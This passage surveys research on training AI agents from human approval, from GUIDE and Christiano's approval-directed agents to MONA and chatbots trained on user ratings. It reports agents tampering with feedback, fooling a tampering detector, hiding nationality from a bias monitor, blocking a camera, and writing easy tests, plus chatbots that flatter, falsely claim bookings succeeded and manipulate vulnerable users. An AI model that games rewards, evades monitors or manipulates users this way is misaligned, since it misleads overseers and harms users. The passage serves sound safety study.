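Nine trainers took part in the Deep TAMER study, and many later studies of real-time feedback had even fewer. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people with no experience of the tasks or the algorithms. Instead of pressing keys, these trainers moved the mouse within an on-screen window to show how well the agent was doing at that moment, on a continuous scale from −1 to 1. The program shifted each rating back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time.

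GUIDE trained agents on a version of Bowling and on two maze games, in which the agent had to find a treasure or catch a moving opponent. In the mazes, the agents saw only the parts they had already explored. GUIDE adds the trainer's rating to the game's coded reward and maximizes the total with γ = 0.99, so it is only partly an approval-maximizing agent. During training, a second network learns to predict the trainer's ratings. When the trainer leaves, these predictions replace the ratings and the agent keeps learning.

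People gave feedback for about ten minutes per game, and the agents then trained for another ten minutes without them. All the methods did about equally well at Bowling. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same learning program's without human feedback. Its average success rate across all 50 trainers was up to 40 points higher than an updated Deep TAMER's.

GUIDE differed from Deep TAMER in using the coded reward, planning ahead, and receiving continuous ratings. Any of these could have helped, so the second comparison doesn't show that maximizing approval alone works badly.

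Zhang and colleagues also gave trainers six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes. As with mountain car, the trainer's skill mattered, and people who scored higher tended to train better agents. The agents trained by the 15 highest scorers came closer to a version trained on a detailed reward written by experts.

The paper doesn't report any agents going in circles to collect approval, even though GUIDE plans ahead and reaching the treasure ends an attempt. The coded reward may explain this, because the maze games subtracted 1 point for every step. If the program simply added the human rating to the coded reward, even constant top ratings would bring a step's total only to 0, so no loop could earn a positive total, while finding the treasure added 10 points. Each attempt also ended after at most 15 seconds, which limited what an agent could gain by delaying.

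### Learning from trainers who have left

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the ratings from the same 50 people to improve training after a person leaves. They first found that the same trainer often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behavior at different times. They suggest that trainers raise their standards, rewarding any exploration at first and later expecting the agent to head for the goal. This fits the finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that people judge an action partly by how the agent has been behaving. But lapses of attention could produce the same pattern, and the recordings can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

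To address this, they compared each rating only with others from the same few seconds. The program takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. If the agent earned 0.2 at one moment and 0.6 at the next, the second was better, whatever standard the trainer was applying. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the program counts them as equal. It then fits a reward model to the pairs with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used.

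With the 15 trainers who scored highest on the tests, this method did better than GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure, which suggests that careful processing can't fully make up for poor ratings.

In a second version, each of the trainers' 50 models predicts which of two moments is better, and the program trains a new model on the combined predictions. If 40 models predict that the first moment is better, the new model learns a fairly strong but not certain preference for it. Agents trained this way did best in every game, whether or not the less skilled trainers were included. In both maze games, they also did better than agents trained on the experts' detailed reward. Simply pooling everyone's comparisons worked less well in the maze games, probably because trainers contradicted each other.

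These agents continued in the maze games for 50 minutes without new human judgements. The 2018 agents exploited their frozen models in a similar situation. Ji and Chen describe no such exploits, and their agents' high success rates make large ones unlikely. Voting may have helped, because an agent would have to find behaviour that many separately trained models overrate. It would help less with the other two faults. For example, if all 50 people had watched the robot hand through the same camera, their models would probably have overrated the fake grasp.

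### How much approval to use, and when to ask for it

GUIDE gives the trainer's rating and the coded reward equal weight. Two 2025 studies varied this balance, with human feedback taken from brain activity. In one, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, a program used a person's brain signals to estimate how likely they were to see a robot arm's action as a mistake. It then converted this estimate into a reward and added it to the task's coded reward.

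The arm succeeded 22% of the time without the brain signals, 37% with the signals weighted at 0.3, and 14% at 0.5. Success varied so much between runs that the differences could be due to chance. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) instead found the best results at a weight of 0.7. It suggests that the right weight depends on the task and on how reliably the program reads the signals.

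The timing of feedback also affects its quality. In 2026, Coroiu and colleagues had people in virtual reality judge how a robot moved around them. Some gave feedback whenever they chose, while others responded when the system prompted them. Unprompted feedback matched people's sense of safety more closely than prompted feedback did. This could be a problem for methods like Christiano and colleagues', in which the program selects what people review, because a person watching the robot may notice something worrying that the program would never have selected.

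## Approval-directed agents: the proposal, the objections and the tests, 2014 to 2026

In TAMER, human trainers rated what an agent had just done. Christiano's approval-directed agent instead acts on its predictions of how a human would rate its actions, and most of the time the human gives no rating. In the text that Arbital hosts, Christiano uses the example of an agent named Arthur, which can keep acting while its human overseer, Hugh, spends the day on the beach.

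### What Arthur does

Suppose Arthur contains a program that can answer questions in English. For each possible action, Arthur asks the program what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

An approval-directed agent is limited by Hugh's judgment. In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the quality of the decisions depends on the weaker of the two.

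Hugh can still gain from having Arthur, because Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings without taking up his time. The imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that the real Hugh would have to make in seconds, and can use assistants and powerful computers. He can also judge much smaller decisions. Instead of rating chess moves, he might rate each choice about which line of play to examine next. If Arthur makes billions of such choices a second, and Hugh would endorse each one after long thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

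Hugh's ratings have to account for Arthur's uncertainty. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh would rate the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should penalize needless caution only slightly, and driving onto a bridge that collapses heavily. If Hugh would rate staying put at 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, Arthur stays, because driving across has an expected rating of only 0.99.

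### Why Christiano prefers approval to goals

One argument for approval-directed agents is that people should notice design mistakes more easily. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, since people who noticed it would interfere. If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the approval-directed agent, merely does careless work. Christiano expects people to notice this quickly, unless Hugh has also approved of actions that conceal it.

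Another reason is that Arthur has no goal of its own to defend. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up by Christiano, describes an agent that has been told to shut down but could serve its user better by staying on. The agent shuts down if the user would approve of its doing so. The follow-up also discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to learn more about what the user wants. An approval-directed agent can reject this plan without a theory of values, because it can easily predict that the user would object.

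Christiano also thinks actions are much easier to judge than futures. People might have to evaluate whole futures lasting billions of years to give an AI the right goal, but they need to know only what the AI knows to guide its next action. For example, if an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it given the AI's evidence, and doesn't have to find out where it is.

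Overseeing the AI becomes harder as it learns more, so the overseer has to improve too. Christiano proposes starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer. The agent, Arthur, could advise the overseer, Hugh, on his ratings, or oversee a more capable successor. This works only if each overseer approves of the next step and can recognize a real improvement. In the follow-up, Christiano leaves open whether a person working with AI assistants for, say, a week could learn enough to judge a more capable system's proposals.

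Too much reflection could also cause trouble, because someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world or decide that they were living in a simulation. A few hours of thought at a desk seems safer to Christiano and is easier to predict.

### How close TAMER comes

TAMER shares Arthur's rule for choosing actions, but the rest of the design differs:

| | TAMER | Christiano's agent |
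|---|---|---|
| Approval it predicts | The trainer's quick key press | The overseer's considered rating |
| Actions the person can rate | Those the agent has just taken | Any action, taken or not |
| Help for the person | None | More time, tools and advice from AI systems |
| Steps inside the program | Fixed by the programmer | Ideally chosen by predicted approval too |

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) credit algorithms such as TAMER with first showing that learning from approval is practical, and describe their own method as a form of Christiano's approval-direction.

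The trainers in the user studies had no AI advisers, so the studies provide no evidence on whether a stronger overseer would keep an agent acting as intended.

### What the agent learns to predict

Arthur depends on accurately predicting Hugh's judgments, including in situations Hugh has never judged. Christiano raised this problem himself. If developers search through many possible programs and keep the one that earns the most approval in tests, that program may not seek approval elsewhere. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having offspring, but people still use contraception. Christiano answered in 2014 that such a search would be just as risky for someone trying to build an agent with a particular goal.

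Accurate predictions carry a different risk. Hugh will overrate some actions because he misunderstands them, and an agent that looks for the highest rating may choose one of those. In the follow-up, Christiano worries about actions so well optimized that just looking at them would distort a person's judgement. He notes that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

Christiano replied that approval should also guide the agent's internal reasoning. The agent, Arthur, would take each step in its reasoning because its overseer, Hugh, would approve of that step, and Hugh would be unlikely to approve of a search for his own blind spots. Christiano was unsure whether anyone could build a capable agent this way, and called this probably the most important question for further research.

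The danger depends on how much an agent can do in one action. Kermitbot had four moves, none of which could mislead anybody by itself. An agent whose single action is a page of text has many more options, and some of them may be very persuasive. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 does not remove this danger, because the persuasion and the approval happen in the same step.

### The dispute over myopic training

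In 2020, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that training agents myopically has major drawbacks and adds little safety. His argument covered Christiano's design and any other myopic training in which the supervisor has to estimate an action's long-term value.

The drawback of judging actions in advance is easiest to see in Go. AlphaGo needed only the results of games to learn which moves had helped. A supervisor who had to judge each move before it was played would have needed to understand the game as well as AlphaGo eventually did. Similarly, a supervisor who has to judge an agent's email before it is sent can't wait for the reply to decide whether the email was good, as they could in ordinary training.

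On safety, Ngo pointed out that a designer can convert any approval function M into a reward function R that leads a far-sighted agent to the same actions:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ × max M(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the highest approval available there. The robot that shuttled in front of the water did so because its model predicted +1 for every step forward and −0.5 for every step back. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a reward of 0.01 for an ordinary step forward and −1.49 for a step back. The reward for the final step into the water is still 1, because the task ends there. Each round of shuttling now has a total reward of about −1.48, so even a far-sighted robot finishes the task.

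The conversion therefore removes the loops without making the agent short-sighted. By the same reasoning, an agent trained on approval may plan far ahead if planning helps it predict which actions the supervisor will rate highly. Rohin Shah, later one of MONA's authors, agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. But he saw little point in the conversion, because the agent can already learn from approval which action is better, and with the converted reward it has to work that out again.

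Shah defended myopic training mainly by arguing that small mistakes in approval do less damage than small mistakes in reward. He cited a boat-racing agent that drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. He argued that a person rating its actions one at a time would not have approved of another circle. The user studies partly support his argument, since approval that trapped far-sighted robots did little harm to myopic ones.

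Ngo's most serious objection concerns manipulation. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, with a supervisor who rates each paragraph by how much it will help the book sell. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the agent is heading towards a novel full of propaganda, a detailed enough prediction will contain the propaganda, and the supervisor may be persuaded by it and rate the first paragraph higher because it began a manipulative plan.

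A vaguer prediction would protect the supervisor from manipulation, but Ngo doubted that it could support ambitious work. Someone supervising the construction of a rocket has to know why the agent needs a particular bolt months before it is fitted. Ngo thought that predictions detailed enough for that would usually be detailed enough to manipulate the supervisor with.

Shah replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait a century to rate an action. He preferred to leave the prediction to an overseer more capable than the agent. One way to build such an overseer is iterated amplification, in which a person uses copies of an AI system to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Another is debate, in which two AI systems point out flaws in each other's arguments for a human judge. Others doubted that separate judgements of single actions would happen to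 add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the judgements are not separate if the supervisor bases them all on the same expected outcome.

The two sides partly assumed different overseers. If the overseer understands more than the agent, Shah's reply is strong, but the agent gives up strategies that the overseer couldn't have recognized. If the agent understands more, the overseer has to judge by results, and Ngo's objection applies. The argument also left open what happens when approval depends on outcomes, which researchers could test.

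### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues worked on the more basic problem of tampering, where an agent interferes with its own feedback. Myopic agents can also tamper, because an action that inflates its own rating will look like a good one.

Suppose an agent can either work, which its overseer rates at 1, or tamper, which the overseer rates at 0. Tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. An ordinary approval agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

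With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating. Say the agent still works and tampers half the time each. Whichever action it asks about, the rating is 10 too high in half the cases, or 5 too high on average. Working therefore gets an average rating of 6 and tampering gets 5, so the inflation no longer favours tampering and the true difference of 1 remains.

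The effect is much like asking permission before every action, except that the overseer can answer later. The overseer also has to be able to rate actions the agent hasn't taken, a feature of Christiano's proposal that TAMER lacks.

Uesato and colleagues tried this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The program stored each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, and an agent could corrupt the feedback by pushing or throwing them. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task with feedback out of its reach. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10:

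| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

A policy gradient method adjusts the probability of each action directly, as COACH does. The last row is a useful baseline because that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes.

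The ordinary agent learned to tamper by moving the blocks because that earned more reward than collecting apples. The plain approval agents mostly did the task and didn't seek out the blocks, but if their route took them past the blocks, they threw or carried them first. Much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore came before decoupling was added. That improvement can't all be attributed to myopia, because the approval agents also had a more informative signal.

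The penalty for detected tampering failed. The researchers trained a detector that caught every episode with tampering when they checked it on a separate agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of its episodes.

The mathematical guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. It fails if an action improves only its own rating, as would happen if an agent talked its overseer into valuing persuasion. The experiments also assumed that approval was accurate. Uesato and colleagues point out that people may find decoupled ratings harder to give, because they have to imagine what an action would have led to.

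### MONA: one step at a time

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors traced the idea to Christiano, partly through Uesato. The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff.

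An agent can take the future into account in two ways. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training passes reward from later steps back to earlier ones, so the agent can discover plans that no person has thought of. MONA leaves this out, so any foresight has to come from the overseer's approval:

MONA reward = immediate reward + approval

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which they expected ordinary training to go wrong. In the main experiments, both kinds of agent received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

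**Writing tests for one's own code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by code that did little more than pass them. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on the thorough tests. It also came across the easy-test strategy during training, but training gave it no incentive to adopt it, because writing the tests earned no reward for making the code easier to write.

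Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by instructing it to behave like a bad programmer. They acknowledge that this may have subtly affected learning.

In the loan application task, the model rewrote an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Another language model checked that text for references to nationality. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

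The ordinarily trained model scored well above that while almost never triggering the check. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given an applicant who earned slightly more than she spent, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio" if she was Welsh and "very little disposable income" if she was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed. The MONA model reached roughly the 0.4 limit, so it gave up the extra reward that came from using nationality.

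The third task took place on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box in the hole earned 1 point, but a camera ended the attempt as soon as it detected a box going in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view with a box first and then get both boxes in, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The researchers also varied the quality of the approval in this task. They calculated it from a program that already did the task as intended, then added random errors. With large errors, the agent often failed unless it could look several steps ahead, but over a range of planning horizons it still did the task well without blocking the camera. With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do anything useful.

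No person gave feedback in any of these experiments, or in those of Uesato and colleagues. The results show what each training method does with a given set of ratings, but not whether people would give good enough ratings or how they would respond to an agent that learned to please them.

### Approval that depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues then tried a version of the loan task that bears on Ngo's objection. They passed the summary to a frozen model, let that model make the loan decision, and used the result as approval, instead of asking a language model to evaluate the summary. The agent still optimized one step at a time.

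The agent again made hidden use of nationality. It learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, even though nobody had trained that model to interpret a code. When approval depends on what actually happened, it can reward the first step for setting up the second, so one-step training no longer prevents the plan.

The researchers therefore recommend basing approval on whether an action looks useful in advance. In the safest version they describe, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves steps that would help. The main experiments used a looser version, in which the overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the agent carries on. At the other extreme, the overseer sees the real outcome and judges the earlier steps by it, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

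Even honest predictions can lead an overseer to approve a hack. If the overseer of the loan task set up a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would see a favourable forecast and approve the summary without learning why the traders expected a high reward.

This supports the part of Ngo's case that says judging by results restores the incentive for long plans. His stronger claim was that the incentive also returns when an overseer only imagines the results. The loan and programming tasks had just two steps and narrow standards for the first, so the overseer hardly had to imagine anything. These tasks can't show what would happen with a novel or a rocket.

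### What MONA costs and what it leaves alone

Because MONA doesn't maximize total reward, its agents will usually earn less reward, which is an advantage only when the reward is wrong. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent probably wouldn't learn such a move, because its overseer would rate it poorly.

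A MONA agent can do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the return an expert would go on to get after it, the agent does at least as well as that expert. It picks the best next step each time, even when the expert would have chosen a different one. The guarantee applies to measured reward and requires exact approval, which no live trainer has supplied.

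Hacks that fit into one step are still possible. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, until a penalty for long programs removed the advantage of doing so. An agent also still gains from persuading its overseer that its current action is good. The researchers advise keeping each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do serious harm by itself. They think single-step hacks are usually easier to catch than those that take several steps.

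MONA also does not guarantee an agent that thinks one step at a time. Training gives the agent no incentive to set up later hacks, but it might develop long-term aims in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this concern largely to Ngo.

Readers of the researchers' blog post raised more practical doubts. One asked whether an agent operating a computer would learn actions that impress the overseer but accomplish nothing. An author answered with the example of booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve of clicking on the menu, but would then see the menu page and approve of going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but would still make the booking. This answer assumes a fairly weak agent whose mistakes are visible at the next step.

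Another reader asked why the overseer shouldn't just choose the actions itself. The authors replied that performance on the thorough tests and the loan decisions rose during training, so the agent was learning something its starting model couldn't do. They conceded that the overseer was stronger than the agent in the programming task, where they had told the agent to program badly.

A third wanted to see MONA tested on tasks that nobody had selected for being easy to hack. The authors wanted that too and had tried more realistic settings at the start, but found it hard to get any multi-step training to work on language models. By the time of this request, the core team had moved on to other projects.

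### A follow-up with learned approval

A year later, independent researcher Nathan Heath took up the box-pushing task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). Heath first checked the original team's released data for neural-network agents. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, it never blocked the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts. These figures come from the released data rather than a new training run.

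Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned version. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training. The agent practiced for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. An agent that can hardly push one box into a hole has little chance of discovering how to block the camera, which takes two boxes. So the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and the low success rate is equally weak evidence that it is useless.

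The learned approval also relied on examples already labelled as hacks, which the program needed to train the second model. A few lines of code can supply those labels in a grid with two boxes and a camera. Real overseers may lack such labels, because MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can tell that a hack has happened.

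## Chatbots trained on their users' approval, 2023 to 2026

In the MONA experiments, language models and formulas supplied the approval. Companies that run chatbots can get it from real people through buttons in their apps. ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites reports from 2023 and 2024 of companies that released chatbots and retrained them on users' feedback. This feedback costs a company nothing, and a chatbot that people like gets more use.

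### One reply as one action

For a chatbot, the situation *s* is the conversation so far and the action *a* is the next reply. Developers typically fit an approval model to people's ratings, then adjust the chatbot to write highly scored replies more often. If the approval model scores each reply separately, training doesn't reward the chatbot for approval that later replies might earn. The chatbot is then myopic in the same sense as a TAMER agent, although a whole reply is a much larger action than one step in a maze.

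Developers can also score a whole conversation, for example by how the user feels at the end, and credit that score to every reply in it. Training can then favor a reply that annoys the user if it leads to a better ending. Chatbots trained this way are closer to the agents that planned ahead for approval.

Chatbots get feedback from far more people than the early agents did, but each person gives very little. Kermitbot had one trainer, while 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand, whereas Cobot's users responded to about one action in twenty.

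A user's messages can also reveal that they are lonely, angry or easily persuaded, and a chatbot can learn to reply differently to such people. TAMER, by contrast, had no information about its trainer's mood.

Finally, chatbots learn from feedback after the conversation. Kermitbot's trainers could see their robot going in circles and start punishing it. A chatbot user who gives a thumbs-down sees no change, because the developer collects the feedback and uses it in a later update. The developer therefore has to notice when training on approval has gone wrong.

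### Hearts and farewells

The most detailed public account of training on live users' reactions is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It describes an approval model called P[Love], which estimates the probability that a user will give a reply a heart, or "Love" reaction. Meta trained the model on a million examples from its Meta AI chatbot. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and whether the reply got a heart. Because hearts are rare, Meta raised the share of examples with a heart to 10%.

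P[Love] predicted users' real reactions well. The researchers used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried each version.

They then trained three versions of a larger language model. During training, the program sampled four candidate replies at a time and learned from the one it selected by score, which is close to TAMER's rule of taking the highest-rated action. Two other reward models, based on expert annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers kept their weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and changed only the weight on P[Love]. Finally, they randomly assigned live users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

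| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is strong evidence that training on approval increases approval from live users, though the absolute change was small: about 100 replies per 100,000 got a heart before, and about 128 did afterwards. The evidence for the 9.7% increase is weaker, because the p-value was 0.034 and the calculation treated every prompt as independent, even though the same person could send many.

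In Han and colleagues' results, the version with the 28% increase lost the most helpfulness, and both versions trained on hearts scored worse on safety. They nevertheless write in their introduction that the increase came with helpfulness and safety maintained.

The most heavily weighted version also learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving. It might answer gibberish with a farewell, then give another after the next message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

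People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The heart may have been for the whole conversation, but the program credited it to the last reply. Cobot made the same kind of mistake with hugs.

The exploit also suits an agent that counts only the reward for its current reply. Suppose an ordinary reply has a 0.1% chance of a heart and a farewell has a 0.2% chance, so the farewell scores higher. But if the farewell ends a conversation that would have had ten more ordinary replies, the agent loses about a 1% chance of a heart. A chatbot trained on the sum of hearts would earn more by continuing the conversation, and might learn to keep users talking when they wanted to leave, much as Kermitbot stayed out of the water to keep collecting praise.

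Farewells probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. They appeared in about two more replies per hundred, so even if those replies received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would add only about 2%. The more visible change was a cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, as people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often. The researchers did not report whether the versions trained on hearts kept more users.

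### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem when it added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that the ratings probably made the shift toward flattery larger, because they can favour agreeable replies.

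A small example shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the program adds the ratings with weight *w*, the totals are:

candid = 0.8 + 0.4w

flattering = 0.6 + 0.9w

The candid reply scores higher until *w* passes 0.4, after which training favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights.

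Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had used in training. If people reward flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and the trial, however many ratings are collected.

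OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

It then promised to test for flattery before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to add an early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

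The episode involved a very large number of live users, but it was not an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with and without the thumbs signal, so its explanation is plausible but untested. Meta's study isolates the effect of users' approval much better.

OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could help if users come to regret flattery they enjoyed at first. But training a model directly for long-term satisfaction would give it more incentive to change what its users want, because the training would reward effects that appear much later.

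### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues had tested more dangerous conversations the year before, using language models to play the users and rate the chatbot's replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. They trained it to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new model.

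| Type of conversation | What the simulated user did | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Described a strong urge, such as to use drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asked for a booking, which failed where the user could not see it | Claim that it had worked, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice | Asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
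| Politics | Asked a question that revealed a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found the same trend with the larger Gemma-2 models.

The booking conversations resemble the case of the robot hand in front of the camera, because the user rewarded a success that had not happened. The advice conversations are the clearest case of a chatbot learning to manipulate its trainer. The chatbot's first reply affected whether the user did something harmful, and the simulation made users enjoy doing it, so they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers admit that this feedback was unrealistic.

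At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users respond sensibly, leaving a small share who could be won over by encouragement. The background information described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else suitable advice. It still learned this when the background did not explicitly describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

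Such a small group can matter because the chatbot can treat its members differently without losing approval from anyone else. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate a harmful reply +1 and a responsible one −1, while the other users do the opposite. A chatbot that is responsible with everyone averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while one that gives harmful replies only to the vulnerable users averages 1. If the chatbot can't tell the users apart, being responsible with everyone earns more approval, because harmful replies to everyone would average −0.96.

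Each therapy conversation had only one chatbot reply, so the chatbot had no later approval to plan for. Scoring one reply at a time therefore does not prevent this harmful behaviour. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two steps. This result reflects the training method more than the safety of planning ahead.

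### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety examples to the training data. The chatbot still behaved harmfully in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It scored better on standard safety tests, however, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers then had another language model check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter removed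 many of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies. The researchers recommend checking conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually cannot do.

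No real person rated a reply in these experiments. They show that a chatbot can learn to find a small group of exploitable users if such a group exists and rewards harm, but they can't establish how many real users would respond this way.

### When the chatbot can't tell users apart

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what a chatbot learns when it can't tell which users want reassurance more than honesty, since most people don't say so. The study used RLVER, an existing training system in which a language model plays users with different private goals. The chatbot's reward was the user's simulated emotional state at the end of the conversation. In the standard mix, 24.6% of the simulated users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

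The researchers trained versions of the same chatbot with this share ranging from 0% to 50%. They tested each version on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

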